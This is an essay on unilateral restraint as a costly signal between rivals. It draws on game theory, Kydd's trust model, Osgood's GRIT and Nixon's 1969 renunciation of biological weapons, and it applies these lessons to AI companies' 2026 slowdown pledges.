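# Historical episodes of unilateral technological restraint as models for signals on AI

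## What is unilateral restraint, and how can it work as a signal?

Unilateral restraint means giving up, pausing or limiting a capability without a binding promise that rivals will do the same. Examples include a government that stops testing nuclear weapons while its adversary continues, and a company that holds back a finished AI model while its competitors sell theirs. The motives include expense, safety, conscience and public opinion at home, but a recurring one in arms races is the hope of changing what a rival thinks. Two powers that would both prefer a less hostile relationship may still arm against each other, because neither can see the other's intentions and each has to prepare for the worst. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. By holding back first, one side accepts some risk or expense so that the other may conclude that no attack is coming.

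Unilateral restraint became a practical question for the AI industry in autumn 2026, when Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, without waiting for other companies to do the same. In late November he disclosed that Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. By then, the industry's motives for its warnings were already in dispute. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk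 also serves as a sales pitch, according to Hsiao (2026) in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. Eli Lifland (2026) went further than Amodei in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, arguing for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to "signal seriousness to China".

Unilateral restraint differs from a treaty, in which each party makes concessions in exchange for the other's, and a serious breach by one can release the other. The distinction can be unclear, since a government may act alone in the hope of a treaty later, or declare a halt that will last only as long as its adversary also refrains. Such a halt is still unilateral if the adversary has promised nothing.

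Abandoning a technology that failed is not restraint, because the owner gives up nothing it wanted. Cases in which a weapon worked but its owner had little use for it are harder to classify, and a suspicious rival will be tempted to treat every renunciation as such a case. Secret restraint still counts as restraint and may make the world safer, but it can't work as a signal while others don't know about it. If the government discloses it years later, the disclosure becomes the signal, and the government has to prove something that no outsider observed.

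### Signals and their costs

A signal is an act or statement from which others infer something they cannot observe. The sender is the party that restrains itself, and the observer is the rival that has to interpret the act. The observer wants to know the sender's type, or hidden disposition. In the simplest case, the sender is either sincere and would keep cooperating, or insincere and would exploit the rival's trust. Reassurance is the attempt to convince a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. Reciprocity is a matching step by the rival in response, with or without an agreement.

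The sale of a used car shows how a costly signal works. The seller knows whether the car is sound, but the buyer doesn't. She can say "It runs perfectly" just as easily when it is false, so the claim is cheap talk and the buyer learns little from it. Now suppose she can charge $1,000 more for the car by offering to pay for all repairs for a year. If the car is sound, she expects repairs of $100 and gains $900 from the offer. If it is bad, she expects repairs of $2,500 and would lose $1,500. The guarantee is a costly signal because only the owner of a sound car gains by offering it, so the buyer can infer the car's condition from it. If it covered only the windshield wipers, both kinds of seller would offer it and the buyer would learn nothing about the car's condition.

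The signal in this example is credible because it would cost a dishonest seller $2,500. The honest seller's $100 hardly matters. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, makes the same observation about states: a credible signal has to be one that a dishonest sender would lose by sending, even if an honest sender loses nothing. A large sacrifice therefore proves nothing by itself, and the observer has to ask whether a hostile government would have made it too. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis made a related distinction between signals sent "on the cheap" and indices, which would take too great a sacrifice to fake or are too much a part of what the actor is, according to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*.

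Costs also fall at different times. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied the theory to AI and defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. It distinguished four kinds:

- A sender ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, for instance to test its AI models, that it would be embarrassed to break.
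- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, as with money spent on testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a developer accepts continuing checks on how it uses the chips in its data centers.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can earn them back. CSET's example is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

Sunk costs fit the definition poorly because the sender has paid them whether or not it keeps its word. They can still be informative if an insincere sender would not have spent the money.

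### The observer's problem

An honest car seller gives up very little to signal honesty, but a state that restrains its military usually gives up more. Yoder reviews the signals that scholars have proposed for reassurance, including unilateral cuts in forces, passing up easy expansion and forgoing offensive weapons, and finds that they generally hurt the honest sender too. A state that disbands divisions is weaker against the rival it wants to reassure and against everyone else. Sincere governments therefore hesitate and prefer small gestures, which a deceitful government can copy without giving up much. Both kinds of government may make the same announcement, and the observer has to act without knowing which kind it faces.

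Assurances of good faith do not help distinguish the two types, because either would give them. At a White House lunch in September 2026, Huang and other technology executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings. He replied that it was important to be honest, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). The reply may well have been true, but it was what game theorists call cheap talk.

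A state that plans to challenge its rivals later has good reason to look cooperative while it is weak, because they would try to hold it back if they knew its aims. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had not yet made any significant attempt to overturn the international order, but some American observers pointed out that even a hostile China would have cooperated, to avoid containment and keep its economy growing. Its cooperation was therefore weak evidence of its intentions, and the United States hedged. A state can also look more hostile than it is. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open trading order or was content to let Britain pay for one.

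Pretending is worthwhile only under three conditions. The observer must be unsure of the sender's goals. The sender must not be so hostile that it would rather take what it wants immediately. And the observer must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the sender, such as by arming or forming alliances; otherwise the sender has no reason to reassure it.

Scholars disagree about how often sincere states can escape the problem. Offensive realists, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe them, hold that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two peaceful powers end up competing. Their opponents argue that a peaceful state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be convincing but is still safe enough to risk. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) showed formally that reassurance can succeed only if trustworthy actors are more willing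 than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

In the propaganda reading, an observer concludes that the sender staged its restraint for public effect or advantage, and that the act carries no information about intent. A grander gesture won't necessarily prevent this reading. Eleanor Power and her co-authors, who study generosity and food sharing, cite experiments suggesting that a grand gesture can damage the giver's reputation for trustworthiness if onlookers think it enhances the giver's prestige.

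### Sincerity, belief and reciprocity

Arguments about past restraint often conflate three questions: whether the sender was sincere, whether the rival believed the sender, and whether the rival reciprocated. The answers can differ, and a claim that restraint "worked" or "failed" may refer to any of them.

Observers can reasonably doubt a sincere act if an insincere sender could have taken the same step just as easily, because the act then tells them little about the sender's sincerity. Restraint can also be real when it is self-interested. A finance minister who wants to save money on tanks and a foreign minister who wants to calm the neighbors may sign the same order, and the army ends up with fewer tanks whichever motive is behind it. The neighbors are safer for the moment in either case, but the motive matters when they try to predict what the government will do once money is plentiful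 again.

A rival that believes the sender means well may still not reciprocate. It may take the chance to pull ahead, or want the capability for reasons unrelated to the sender. Conversely, a rival may match a step it distrusts because its own voters demand it or because it wanted the savings anyway. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, distanced his company from calls for a coordinated AI slowdown, saying that each company must ensure its own technology is safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His refusal to reciprocate does not show what he thought of anyone's motives.

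Sincerity, belief and reciprocity also require different evidence. A sender's internal papers can help show whether it was sincere. The rival's intelligence estimates and records of its private deliberations are better evidence of belief than its public statements, since a government may go on calling an offer propaganda after its own analysts have begun to take it seriously. Evidence of reciprocity comes from what the rival did and when, though a matching step that follows an act of restraint may have had some other cause.

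### Six questions to put to an act of restraint

How much an observer could reasonably have learned from a given act depends on the answers to six questions.

1. What did it cost? The sum needs two columns, one for a sincere sender and one for an insincere one. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported. That speaks to the first column. An observer would also want to know whether a company with no interest in restraint might have accepted the same delay, given that Anthropic used the time to protect its model from theft and improve its alignment, which have value to any developer.

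2. Who could see it? A rival cannot learn from an act that it does not notice. Publicity brings in other audiences, such as voters, allies, customers and investors, and every additional audience gives the rival another possible explanation for the act.

3. Could outsiders check it? Verification covers inspections, seismic stations that pick up underground explosions, and anything else that lets outsiders confirm that the restraint is real. For AI, Amodei described embedded evaluators as the key step in making commitments to a slower pace verifiable. Verification establishes what the sender did. Why the sender did it remains a matter of inference.

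4. Could the sender undo it? A government can end a moratorium, a declared and usually temporary halt, with a single order, whereas it needs years to rebuild a dismantled factory. Easy reversal makes restraint safer for a sincere sender to try, and for the same reason less convincing.

5. Did the sender's other conduct fit? A state may hold back where it has little at stake and compete hard where it has much. Yoder notes that a hostile sender wants its cooperative acts to seem connected to the issues the observer cares about most, and its uncooperative acts to seem connected to trifles. Observers therefore look at the whole record. Later in the same month as Amodei's first call for a slowdown, three sources said that Anthropic was considering a new model release to counter the momentum of its rival OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of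 IPO, sources say* (2026). A release of a finished model is compatible with slower development of the next one, but a skeptic will count it against the sender.

6. Did the sender carry it through? An announcement is a promise until the tanks leave or the deadline passes. Public embarrassment is a weak guarantee here. Domestic audiences are often hawkish, Yoder observes, and a leader who takes back a concession to an adversary may pay little for it at home.

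### The cases

Four cases of restraint by states can help answer these questions. In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on behalf of the United States. The Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests in 1958 and again in 1985, each time without an American commitment to do the same. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops. South Africa built and dismantled six nuclear weapons in secret, then disclosed this in 1993.

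An early example among AI developers came in 2019, when OpenAI released smaller versions of its text generator GPT-2 first and held back the full model over fears of misuse. The slowdown pledges of 2026 are the latest. In these cases the sender is a company, and its observers include competing firms and foreign governments. CSET cautions that companies may think about costs differently from governments and may have interests at odds with their home country's. An official in Beijing who reads a pledge from an American AI company has to judge the company's intentions and guess whether Washington or the company's competitors would let its restraint make any difference.

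## When should a rival believe an act of restraint?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far an act of restraint should change an observer's mind. The observer starts from a prior, which is its estimate, before the act, of the chance that the sender is sincere. Once the sender has restrained itself, the estimate becomes:

(prior × chance of restraint if sincere) ÷ (prior × chance of restraint if sincere + (1 − prior) × chance of restraint if insincere)

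Suppose an observer initially puts the probability that a sender is sincere at 0.2, and a sincere sender would restrain itself with probability 0.9. If an insincere sender would do so with probability 0.6, the observer can expect sincere restraint in 18% of cases (0.2 × 0.9) and insincere restraint in 48% (0.8 × 0.6). Seeing restraint therefore raises the probability that the sender is sincere only to 18/66, or about 0.27. If an insincere sender would restrain itself with probability 0.1 instead, insincere restraint falls to 8% of cases, and seeing restraint raises that probability to 18/26, or about 0.69. The sincere sender behaves the same way in both examples, so the results differ only because of what an insincere sender would do, which the observer has to estimate without seeing it.

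### How much belief is enough?

Whether 0.27 or 0.69 is enough to act on depends on what the observer stands to gain and lose. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the standard model of this choice in his 2000 article and extended it in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Two players each decide whether to cooperate (for instance, by limiting their arms) or to defect (by building more). Each knows its own type but not the other's. The following payoffs fit the model:

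| Outcome | Payoff to a sincere player | Payoff to an insincere player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| It exploits a cooperator | 2 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| The other player exploits it | 0 | 0 |

An insincere player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. A sincere player wants to cooperate only if the other player will too. If it believes with probability p that the other player is sincere, it earns an average of 3p by cooperating and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, by defecting. Cooperating is therefore better only if p is greater than 0.5.

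With a belief of 0.69 the observer should reciprocate, but with 0.27 it should keep arming, even though the act of restraint has improved its opinion of the sender. The more harm misplaced trust would do, the stronger the belief the observer needs. If being exploited meant losing a war, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0, the observer would need a belief of at least 0.83 to reciprocate, so 0.69 would no longer be enough.

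### When a cost separates the types

A signal separates sincere senders from insincere ones if, like the car seller's guarantee, it is worth sending only for the sincere. Suppose a sincere sender would gain 2 from mutual trust, while an insincere one would gain 1.5 from deceiving the rival. If sending the signal means giving up 1, both types send it and the rival learns nothing. If it means giving up 2.5, neither sends it. The signal works only if the sacrifice is between 1.5 and 2. At 1.75, the sincere sender still gains 0.25, while the insincere one would lose 0.25.

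This window exists only because the sincere sender has more to gain. If deception were worth 2.5, the impostor would be willing to give up more than the honest sender to be believed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) identify this problem for a United States that is about to gain overwhelming power from AI and wants to assure other countries that it would not use that power to destroy them. Both a restrained and an aggressive America would want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would gain more because it could go on to dominate everyone else. It would therefore make any upfront sacrifice that a restrained America would make.

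Kydd's model gets around this difficulty because cooperation itself costs the two types different amounts. The players meet twice. The first round has different stakes from the second, usually lower ones, and each player sees what the other did before the second begins. Let s be the size of the first-round stakes relative to the second, and let each player start with a belief of 0.2 that the other is sincere. Suppose also that each expects sincere players to cooperate in the first round and insincere ones to defect. With the payoffs in the table, the calculation runs as follows:

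1. Being trusted by a sincere opponent raises a player's second-round payoff from 1 to 3, whatever its own type. The chance of meeting such an opponent is 0.2, so a reputation for sincerity is worth 0.4 on average.
2. An insincere player who cooperates in the first round gives up s whichever opponent it meets. It gets 2s instead of 3s from a cooperator, and nothing instead of s from a defector.
3. A sincere player also gives up s if its opponent defects. But if the opponent cooperates, it gains s, because it prefers mutual cooperation to exploitation. Its average cost is 0.8s − 0.2s, or 0.6s.
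4. The types separate if cooperating costs the insincere player more than 0.4 and the sincere player less. That requires s to be between 0.4 and about 0.67.

Below that range, an impostor cooperates in the first round in the hope of a bigger prize in the second, and above it even a sincere player is too afraid to cooperate. Kydd concluded optimistically that two sincere states can always find a first step of the right size, however deep their mistrust, and that deeper mistrust only requires a smaller step. That is true in the model, but the range also narrows as mistrust deepens. At an initial belief of 0.05, it runs from 0.10 to about 0.11. No government can measure the stakes of a missile cut that finely, let alone work out how its rival measures them.

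In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had 321 people, almost all undergraduates, play this game for money, with payoffs in the same proportions as in the table. The players behaved broadly as Kydd's logic suggests. When the first-round stakes were a fifth of the second-round stakes, sincere players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of sincerity. When the first-round stakes were twice the second-round stakes, sincere players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, though fewer players cooperated.

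But two sincere players often failed to recognize each other. When Yoder and Haynes pooled the results for all levels of initial trust, the rate of mutual cooperation between sincere players in the second round peaked at just over 40%. When the chance of meeting a sincere partner was one in three, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Some of this caution lost players money. When the chance was two in three and the first-round stakes were 0.6, a sincere player could expect 91 cents from cooperating at the start and 65 cents from refusing. Yoder and Haynes allow that officials may reason better than students, but the students knew the exact odds and payoffs, which governments have to guess.

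### Many small steps or one that hurts?

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a gentler approach, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, invites the other to respond in some form, and then carries out the step in a way the other can check. It keeps taking such steps for a considerable time, even if the rival does not respond at once or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. If the rival reciprocates, the steps become larger, as Radio Free's *Escalation or Reconciliation* (2022) describes.

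Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the sender's security, according to an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center. According to the same essay, President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he made his own overture to Moscow in 1963. Bidgood (2021) notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* that Kennedy's papers list a copy sent by a correspondent in Ann Arbor.

Osgood limited each step to what the sender could lose without endangering its security. In Kydd's model, the step must be large enough that an impostor would refuse to take it. A step within Osgood's limit may fall well short of Kydd's requirement, since a step that keeps the sender secure will often also leave an impostor free to carry out its plans.

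Many weak signals could add up to a strong one. In the first example above, a sincere sender was one and a half times as likely as an insincere one to restrain itself, and one act of restraint raised the observer's belief that the sender was sincere from 0.2 to 0.27. If each later act were independent and equally informative, the fourth act would raise that belief past 0.5, to 0.56. But the acts are probably not independent. A sender that has decided to pretend will perform all four if each requires little sacrifice. The observer has then seen the result of a single decision, and its belief should stay at 0.27.

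GRIT guards better against impostors because its steps grow. An impostor can match the early steps with almost no sacrifice, but as they get larger it must eventually give up something it wants or drop out. Kydd's model also starts with a small step when trust is low, so the two approaches differ more on when the observer should start to believe than on where to begin.

According to Bidgood, the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler objected that GRIT does not ensure that a partner who was reliable over small matters will stay reliable as the stakes rise, and that the temptation to cheat grows with each round. In 1980 Osgood published a longer list of conditions that put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. That protection makes GRIT safer to try, but it also makes each step easier for an insincere initiator to imitate.

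The observer must also decide how quickly to reciprocate. If it matches each concession quickly, a hostile sender has good reason to cooperate for the reward, so cooperation becomes weaker evidence of good intentions. If it responds slowly, it learns more but gives up the benefits of cooperating in the meantime. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* models this tradeoff formally. Applied to GRIT, the model suggests that a series of matched steps may calm a rivalry without revealing whether either side is sincere. That can still be worthwhile, as long as neither side treats the calm as proof of sincerity.

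Recent advice combines elements of both approaches. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) come closer to Kydd in recommending steps that are hard to reverse and involve enough sacrifice to show genuine interest. Like Osgood, they want the sender to carry out its promise in full view whether or not the rival reciprocates, or even believes it. They would also raise the idea with the rival in private before any public announcement, to reduce the risk that it will dismiss the step as propaganda. They draw these lessons from only three American and Soviet cases. Their first recommendation also creates a risk that GRIT was meant to avoid, because a sincere government that can't reverse its restraint must keep to it even if the rival takes advantage.

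### Four ways to pay

The timing of a cost matters as well as its size. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) distinguishes the four kinds of cost that CSET later applied to AI by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the total depends on what the sender does next. A government that publicly vows never to resume nuclear testing ties its hands. The expense of demolishing a weapons plant is a sunk cost, and the yearly expense of hosting foreign inspectors is an installment cost. A deposit that a third party will return only if the government keeps its promise is a reducible cost. Many real acts combine several of these. Demolishing the plant, for example, also partly ties the government's hands, since rebuilding would take years.

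Quek tested the four kinds on 1,707 American adults. They read that one country had threatened another with war over a piece of territory, and that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. With tied hands, sunk costs and installment costs, only a cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0. Reducible costs made it more believable even at 2. These results fit the idea that low-cost gestures achieve little, but the participants were judging a threat, and a promise of restraint may work differently.

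Reassurance is probably harder to make credible than a threat. A leader who threatens war can stake his reputation on the threat, and he loses nothing by doing so if he means it. Yoder finds few equivalents for a leader who wants to reassure a rival, partly because reassurance has to hold for many years and a successor may not feel bound by the promise. States also rarely spend money solely to send a signal. Altman and Quek (2024) found almost no clear-cut cases of these sunk-cost signals. They argue that governments prefer spending that improves their chances in a war or pays some of its costs in advance, and a government that wants to look peaceful can hardly do either.

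For AI, Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals. The United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it used its AI systems to threaten another country's survival. Unlike a public vow, this would not depend on American voters punishing a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. But the deposit might have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination, and the arrangement has little precedent. It also would not help much if the sender's type changed. The calculations above treat sincerity as fixed, but governments change hands, and great power may change the aims of those who hold it. Patell and Guest see continuing diplomacy as a partial remedy because it gives the observer fresh evidence.

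Their case is extreme, and they stress that less reassurance would be enough if rivals doubted that such an advantage was possible, or that the United States would want to use it this way. Modest reassurance may be enough for a rival that is only slightly inclined to attack.

### The observer who expects a trick

The main objection is that real observers may refuse to learn. In *The belief system and national images*, Holsti (1962) examined how John Foster Dulles, US secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, saw the Soviet Union. Holsti argued that decision-makers act on their image of a rival, which depends on wider beliefs that may be wrong. Dulles regarded the Soviet leadership as hostile by nature. When its conduct softened, he tended to attribute the change to weakness or the failure of harsher tactics, and his opinion of its character stayed the same. Scholars call this the "inherent bad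 faith" model.

When Moscow announced in May 1956 that it would shrink its army, Dulles observed that the discharged men would move into an industrial system devoted to heavy industry and arms manufacture, according to a survey of press reactions in Taiwan Today. On that view, either enlarging or shrinking the army would be a threat.

Under Bayes' rule, restraint leaves an observer's belief unchanged if the observer gives sincerity a prior probability of zero, or assumes that an impostor would make any given concession as readily as a sincere sender. The second position is hard to hold consistently. In the first example above, restraint raises belief from 0.2 to 0.27, and a failure to show restraint lowers it to about 0.06. These shifts must balance when each is weighted by how likely it is. An observer who would have taken continued nuclear tests as evidence of hostility must therefore take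 a halt as at least some evidence against it, and cannot consistently count both as evidence of hostility.

Distrusting a particular concession doesn't prove that an observer has a closed mind. The Scripps-Howard newspapers objected in 1956 that Soviet troop cuts meant nothing without comparable cuts in weapons. If they were right, a hostile Soviet Union would have made the same cuts, so Bayes' rule supports their skepticism. A critic who accuses an observer of bad faith has to show that the observer would have dismissed even a concession too damaging for a hostile rival to make. The best way to answer a skeptic is to make such a concession, as Kydd thinks Gorbachev eventually did.

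Dulles's own record is less clear-cut than the model named for his way of thinking. In a discussion of an intelligence estimate, he granted that Soviet behavior had improved and that the Soviets might ultimately become more civilized, although he still thought their intentions were bad. Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, concludes that both he and President Dwight Eisenhower changed their view of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only by 1956, three years after Stalin's death. They seem to have learned slowly rather than not at all, but that may not help a sender that has given up something valuable and needs an answer within months.

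Observers also differ in their biases. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) argues that people tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and dismiss what doesn't, so two officials can look at the same troop cut and disagree about whether it was costly to the sender. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, some sincere players refused to cooperate in the first round even though cooperating was in their interest. When these pessimists saw their partner cooperate, their trust rose by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.25 among those who had cooperated themselves. They also guessed their partner's type correctly only 65% of the time, against 79%. The pessimists did learn from what they saw, but too little. A government is likely to contain people of both kinds, so a sender's chances of being believed depend partly on who is in office when it acts, and on whether its restraint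 lasts long enough for someone else to take over.

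## Why did Moscow disbelieve Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons?

The United States has kept to its renunciation of biological weapons since November 1969. Yet twenty-two years later, in December 1991, Soviet officers touring the former American germ weapons sites were still looking for hidden laboratories, and their own government had meanwhile built the largest biological weapons program in history. American intelligence was partly to blame, because it had secretly led Moscow to think that the renunciation was a lie.

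### How Nixon decided

By the late 1960s the US Army had a working biological arsenal. It included the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, along with three agents meant to sicken people rather than kill them and two toxins (poisons that living things make). In the largest of a series of trials over the Pacific in 1964, a 32-mile-long cloud of infectious bacteria drifted more than 60 miles before it became harmless, according to arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker's *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000).

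Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, prompted the review that ended the program. Protesters were picketing Fort Detrick in Maryland, the center of American germ research, and in 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had killed some 3,000 sheep. In spring 1969 Laird urged Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to have the National Security Council examine chemical and biological weapons immediately. Kissinger took the idea to Nixon, and the study went ahead as National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). Laird wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped chemical warfare together with biological research, according to declassified papers summarized in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. His own department was slow to contribute, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October.

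Nixon's science advisers doubted that commanders had much use for weapons that take days to work and depend on the weather. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and friend of Kissinger's, objected to them because they were cheap. On a visit to Fort Detrick in 1963, he asked why the Army made anthrax spores, and an officer told him that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop, because the United States could afford the most expensive weapons in the world and had no interest in helping to develop a cheap one that anybody could have, as he recalled in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. Defense planners similarly feared that poorer countries would adopt germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb".

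When the National Security Council met on November 18, only the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive biological program. The meeting dealt mostly with chemical weapons, tear gas and herbicides, which suggests that biological weapons had few other defenders. On November 25, Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, both lethal and incapacitating, and limit its biological research to defense.

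The war in Vietnam gave Nixon another motive. The United States was under heavy criticism for using herbicides and tear gas there, and Tucker suggests that Nixon may have hoped to deflect it by giving up biological weapons, while remaining free to modernize the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more. The secret order that Kissinger signed on the day of the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), fits this interpretation because it kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted herbicides and riot control agents from the ban on first use. Nixon also wanted the Senate to approve the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and State Department historians describe the renunciation as a way to prepare for that vote.

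Nixon did not much need the Soviet Union to believe him. He meant the message that biological weapons were militarily useless mainly for countries that did not yet have them, and the message about American morals for critics of the Vietnam War.

### What the United States gave up

Even if the United States was sincere, it lost little by renouncing biological weapons. It still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack and chemical weapons to answer a chemical one. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. Governments presumably give up weapons like these more readily than ones they depend on, so most historical cases of restraint may be ones in which the government gave up little.

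The more serious weakness of the renunciation as a signal was that a deceitful United States would also have lost little by it. It could have destroyed its bombs in front of reporters and kept its cultures in a freezer. Bacteria multiply, so a state with seed stock and the right equipment doesn't need a large store of finished weapons. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Ken Alibek, who became the second-ranking official of the main Soviet germ weapons agency, calculated in 1988 that its plants could go from refrigerated seed stock to enough anthrax to arm long-range missiles in 10 to 14 days. The United States would have needed longer after converting its plants, but a Soviet planner who knew those figures would have considered empty bunkers weak evidence that it had given up the weapons.

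Some of the sacrifice was harder to fake. About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs, by Alibek's account, and most of Fort Detrick's buildings went to the National Cancer Institute. A government planning to resume open production would not have let so many skilled workers go. But the United States could still have kept a smaller program elsewhere, as Soviet officials came to allege.

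Nixon's public explanation may have deepened Soviet disbelief. He said that biological weapons were unpredictable, potentially uncontrollable and capable of starting global epidemics. Tucker calls these claims demonstrably false, since the Army's trials had shown that its agents behaved fairly predictably and none of them spread from person to person. Soviet scientists had weaponized many of the same agents, so they could judge the argument for themselves and had reason to wonder why a president would give up a weapon on grounds that his own experts could have corrected.

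### The toxin loophole

The announcement also left out toxins, although the Army stocked both botulinum, which can kill, and a staphylococcal toxin that incapacitates. Toxins come from living things but are not alive and cannot multiply, so officials could argue that they were chemicals and that the renunciation did not cover them. The New York Times soon reported that government agencies disagreed about this.

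Meselson remembers three positions on toxins. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them however they were made, and Laird wanted to keep those that chemists could synthesize without using bacteria. The State Department wanted to give up all of them because it would look bad for the United States to want to poison people. Kissinger recommended Laird's position, and Meselson thinks he did so because he was reluctant to quarrel with Laird. Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing for a complete ban. Most of it was technical, but it had a section on the president's authority and credibility, based on a newspaper editorial whose writer asked how Nixon could renounce one such weapon and accept botulism.

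Nixon chose the complete ban on toxins in February 1970, at Key Biscayne, Florida. Kissinger later told Meselson that the section on credibility was the only part that mattered to the president, and that nobody cared about toxins anyway. Meselson was recalling a private remark more than fifty years later, but his account fits the other evidence that the United States gave up little by renouncing the weapons.

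The White House gave a different reason in public. It explained that making toxins in quantity would require plants much like those that make germs, and that if the United States kept running such plants, other countries would find it hard to know that they were producing only toxins. Arguments from an observer's point of view are rare in the record of this decision. A dishonest government could have used an exception for toxins to hide germ production, so the United States had to give up the exception, even if it would have honored the limits, to make the rest of its promise believable.

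The same argument applied to much of what the United States kept. A laboratory that breeds anthrax to test a vaccine has many of the same rooms and machines as one that breeds it for a bomb. Nixon had told the public that research would be for defense, but his classified order, NSDM 35, did not rule out work on the "offensive aspects" of germs if scientists needed it to decide what defenses were necessary. The clause was reasonable, since designing a mask or a vaccine requires some idea of the attack. But it also meant that even an honest American program would include some experiments that looked offensive, and inspectors could not observe the scientists' purpose, which was what separated defensive work from offensive work.

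### What Soviet visitors could check

The United States destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972 and let American and foreign journalists watch. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) recounts that Petrovsky later complained the visit had been superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the buildings much as the Army had left them and had to trust the Americans about the rest.

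Alibek says of himself and his colleagues, "We didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement." He was about 19 at the time and joined the Soviet program only in the mid-1970s, so his statement is better evidence of what its staff believed later than of what the leadership thought in 1969. Other witnesses support him on the later period. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same, though some thought the briefings were crude propaganda.

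The usual Soviet story was that the Pentagon had closed its laboratories and handed the work to universities and private companies. It was hard to refute, because every closed laboratory was consistent with it. It also described what the Soviet Union itself was doing. Alibek's agency passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and his colleagues assumed that the US Army's new medical institute at Fort Detrick, officially devoted to defense, was the same kind of front. Zilinskas sees similar mirror imaging in the Soviet response to a 1970 article in an American military journal about weapons that might one day attack particular ethnic groups. He believes that Soviet readers took the article as a sign of official approval, which it almost always would have been in the Soviet Union.

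American conduct partly supported the skeptics' case. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA still had a few grams of shellfish toxin, in violation of Nixon's order. The amount was too small to be an arsenal, but its discovery showed that an American agency could disobey the president on biological weapons and conceal it for five years.

Inspections came much later, in December 1991, when Alibek and a Soviet delegation visited four sites that the delegation had chosen, including Fort Detrick, the Dugway testing ground in Utah and the old weapons plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. At Fort Detrick the visitors demanded to see a suspicious cone-shaped building and found road salt inside. One visitor tasted the salt, and another climbed onto a laboratory bench and began to remove ceiling tiles. At Pine Bluff Alibek saw dust on the floor, cracked insulation on the tanks and an abandoned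 notebook from 1973. He also learned that the laboratory working on anthrax vaccines had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet program had two thousand.

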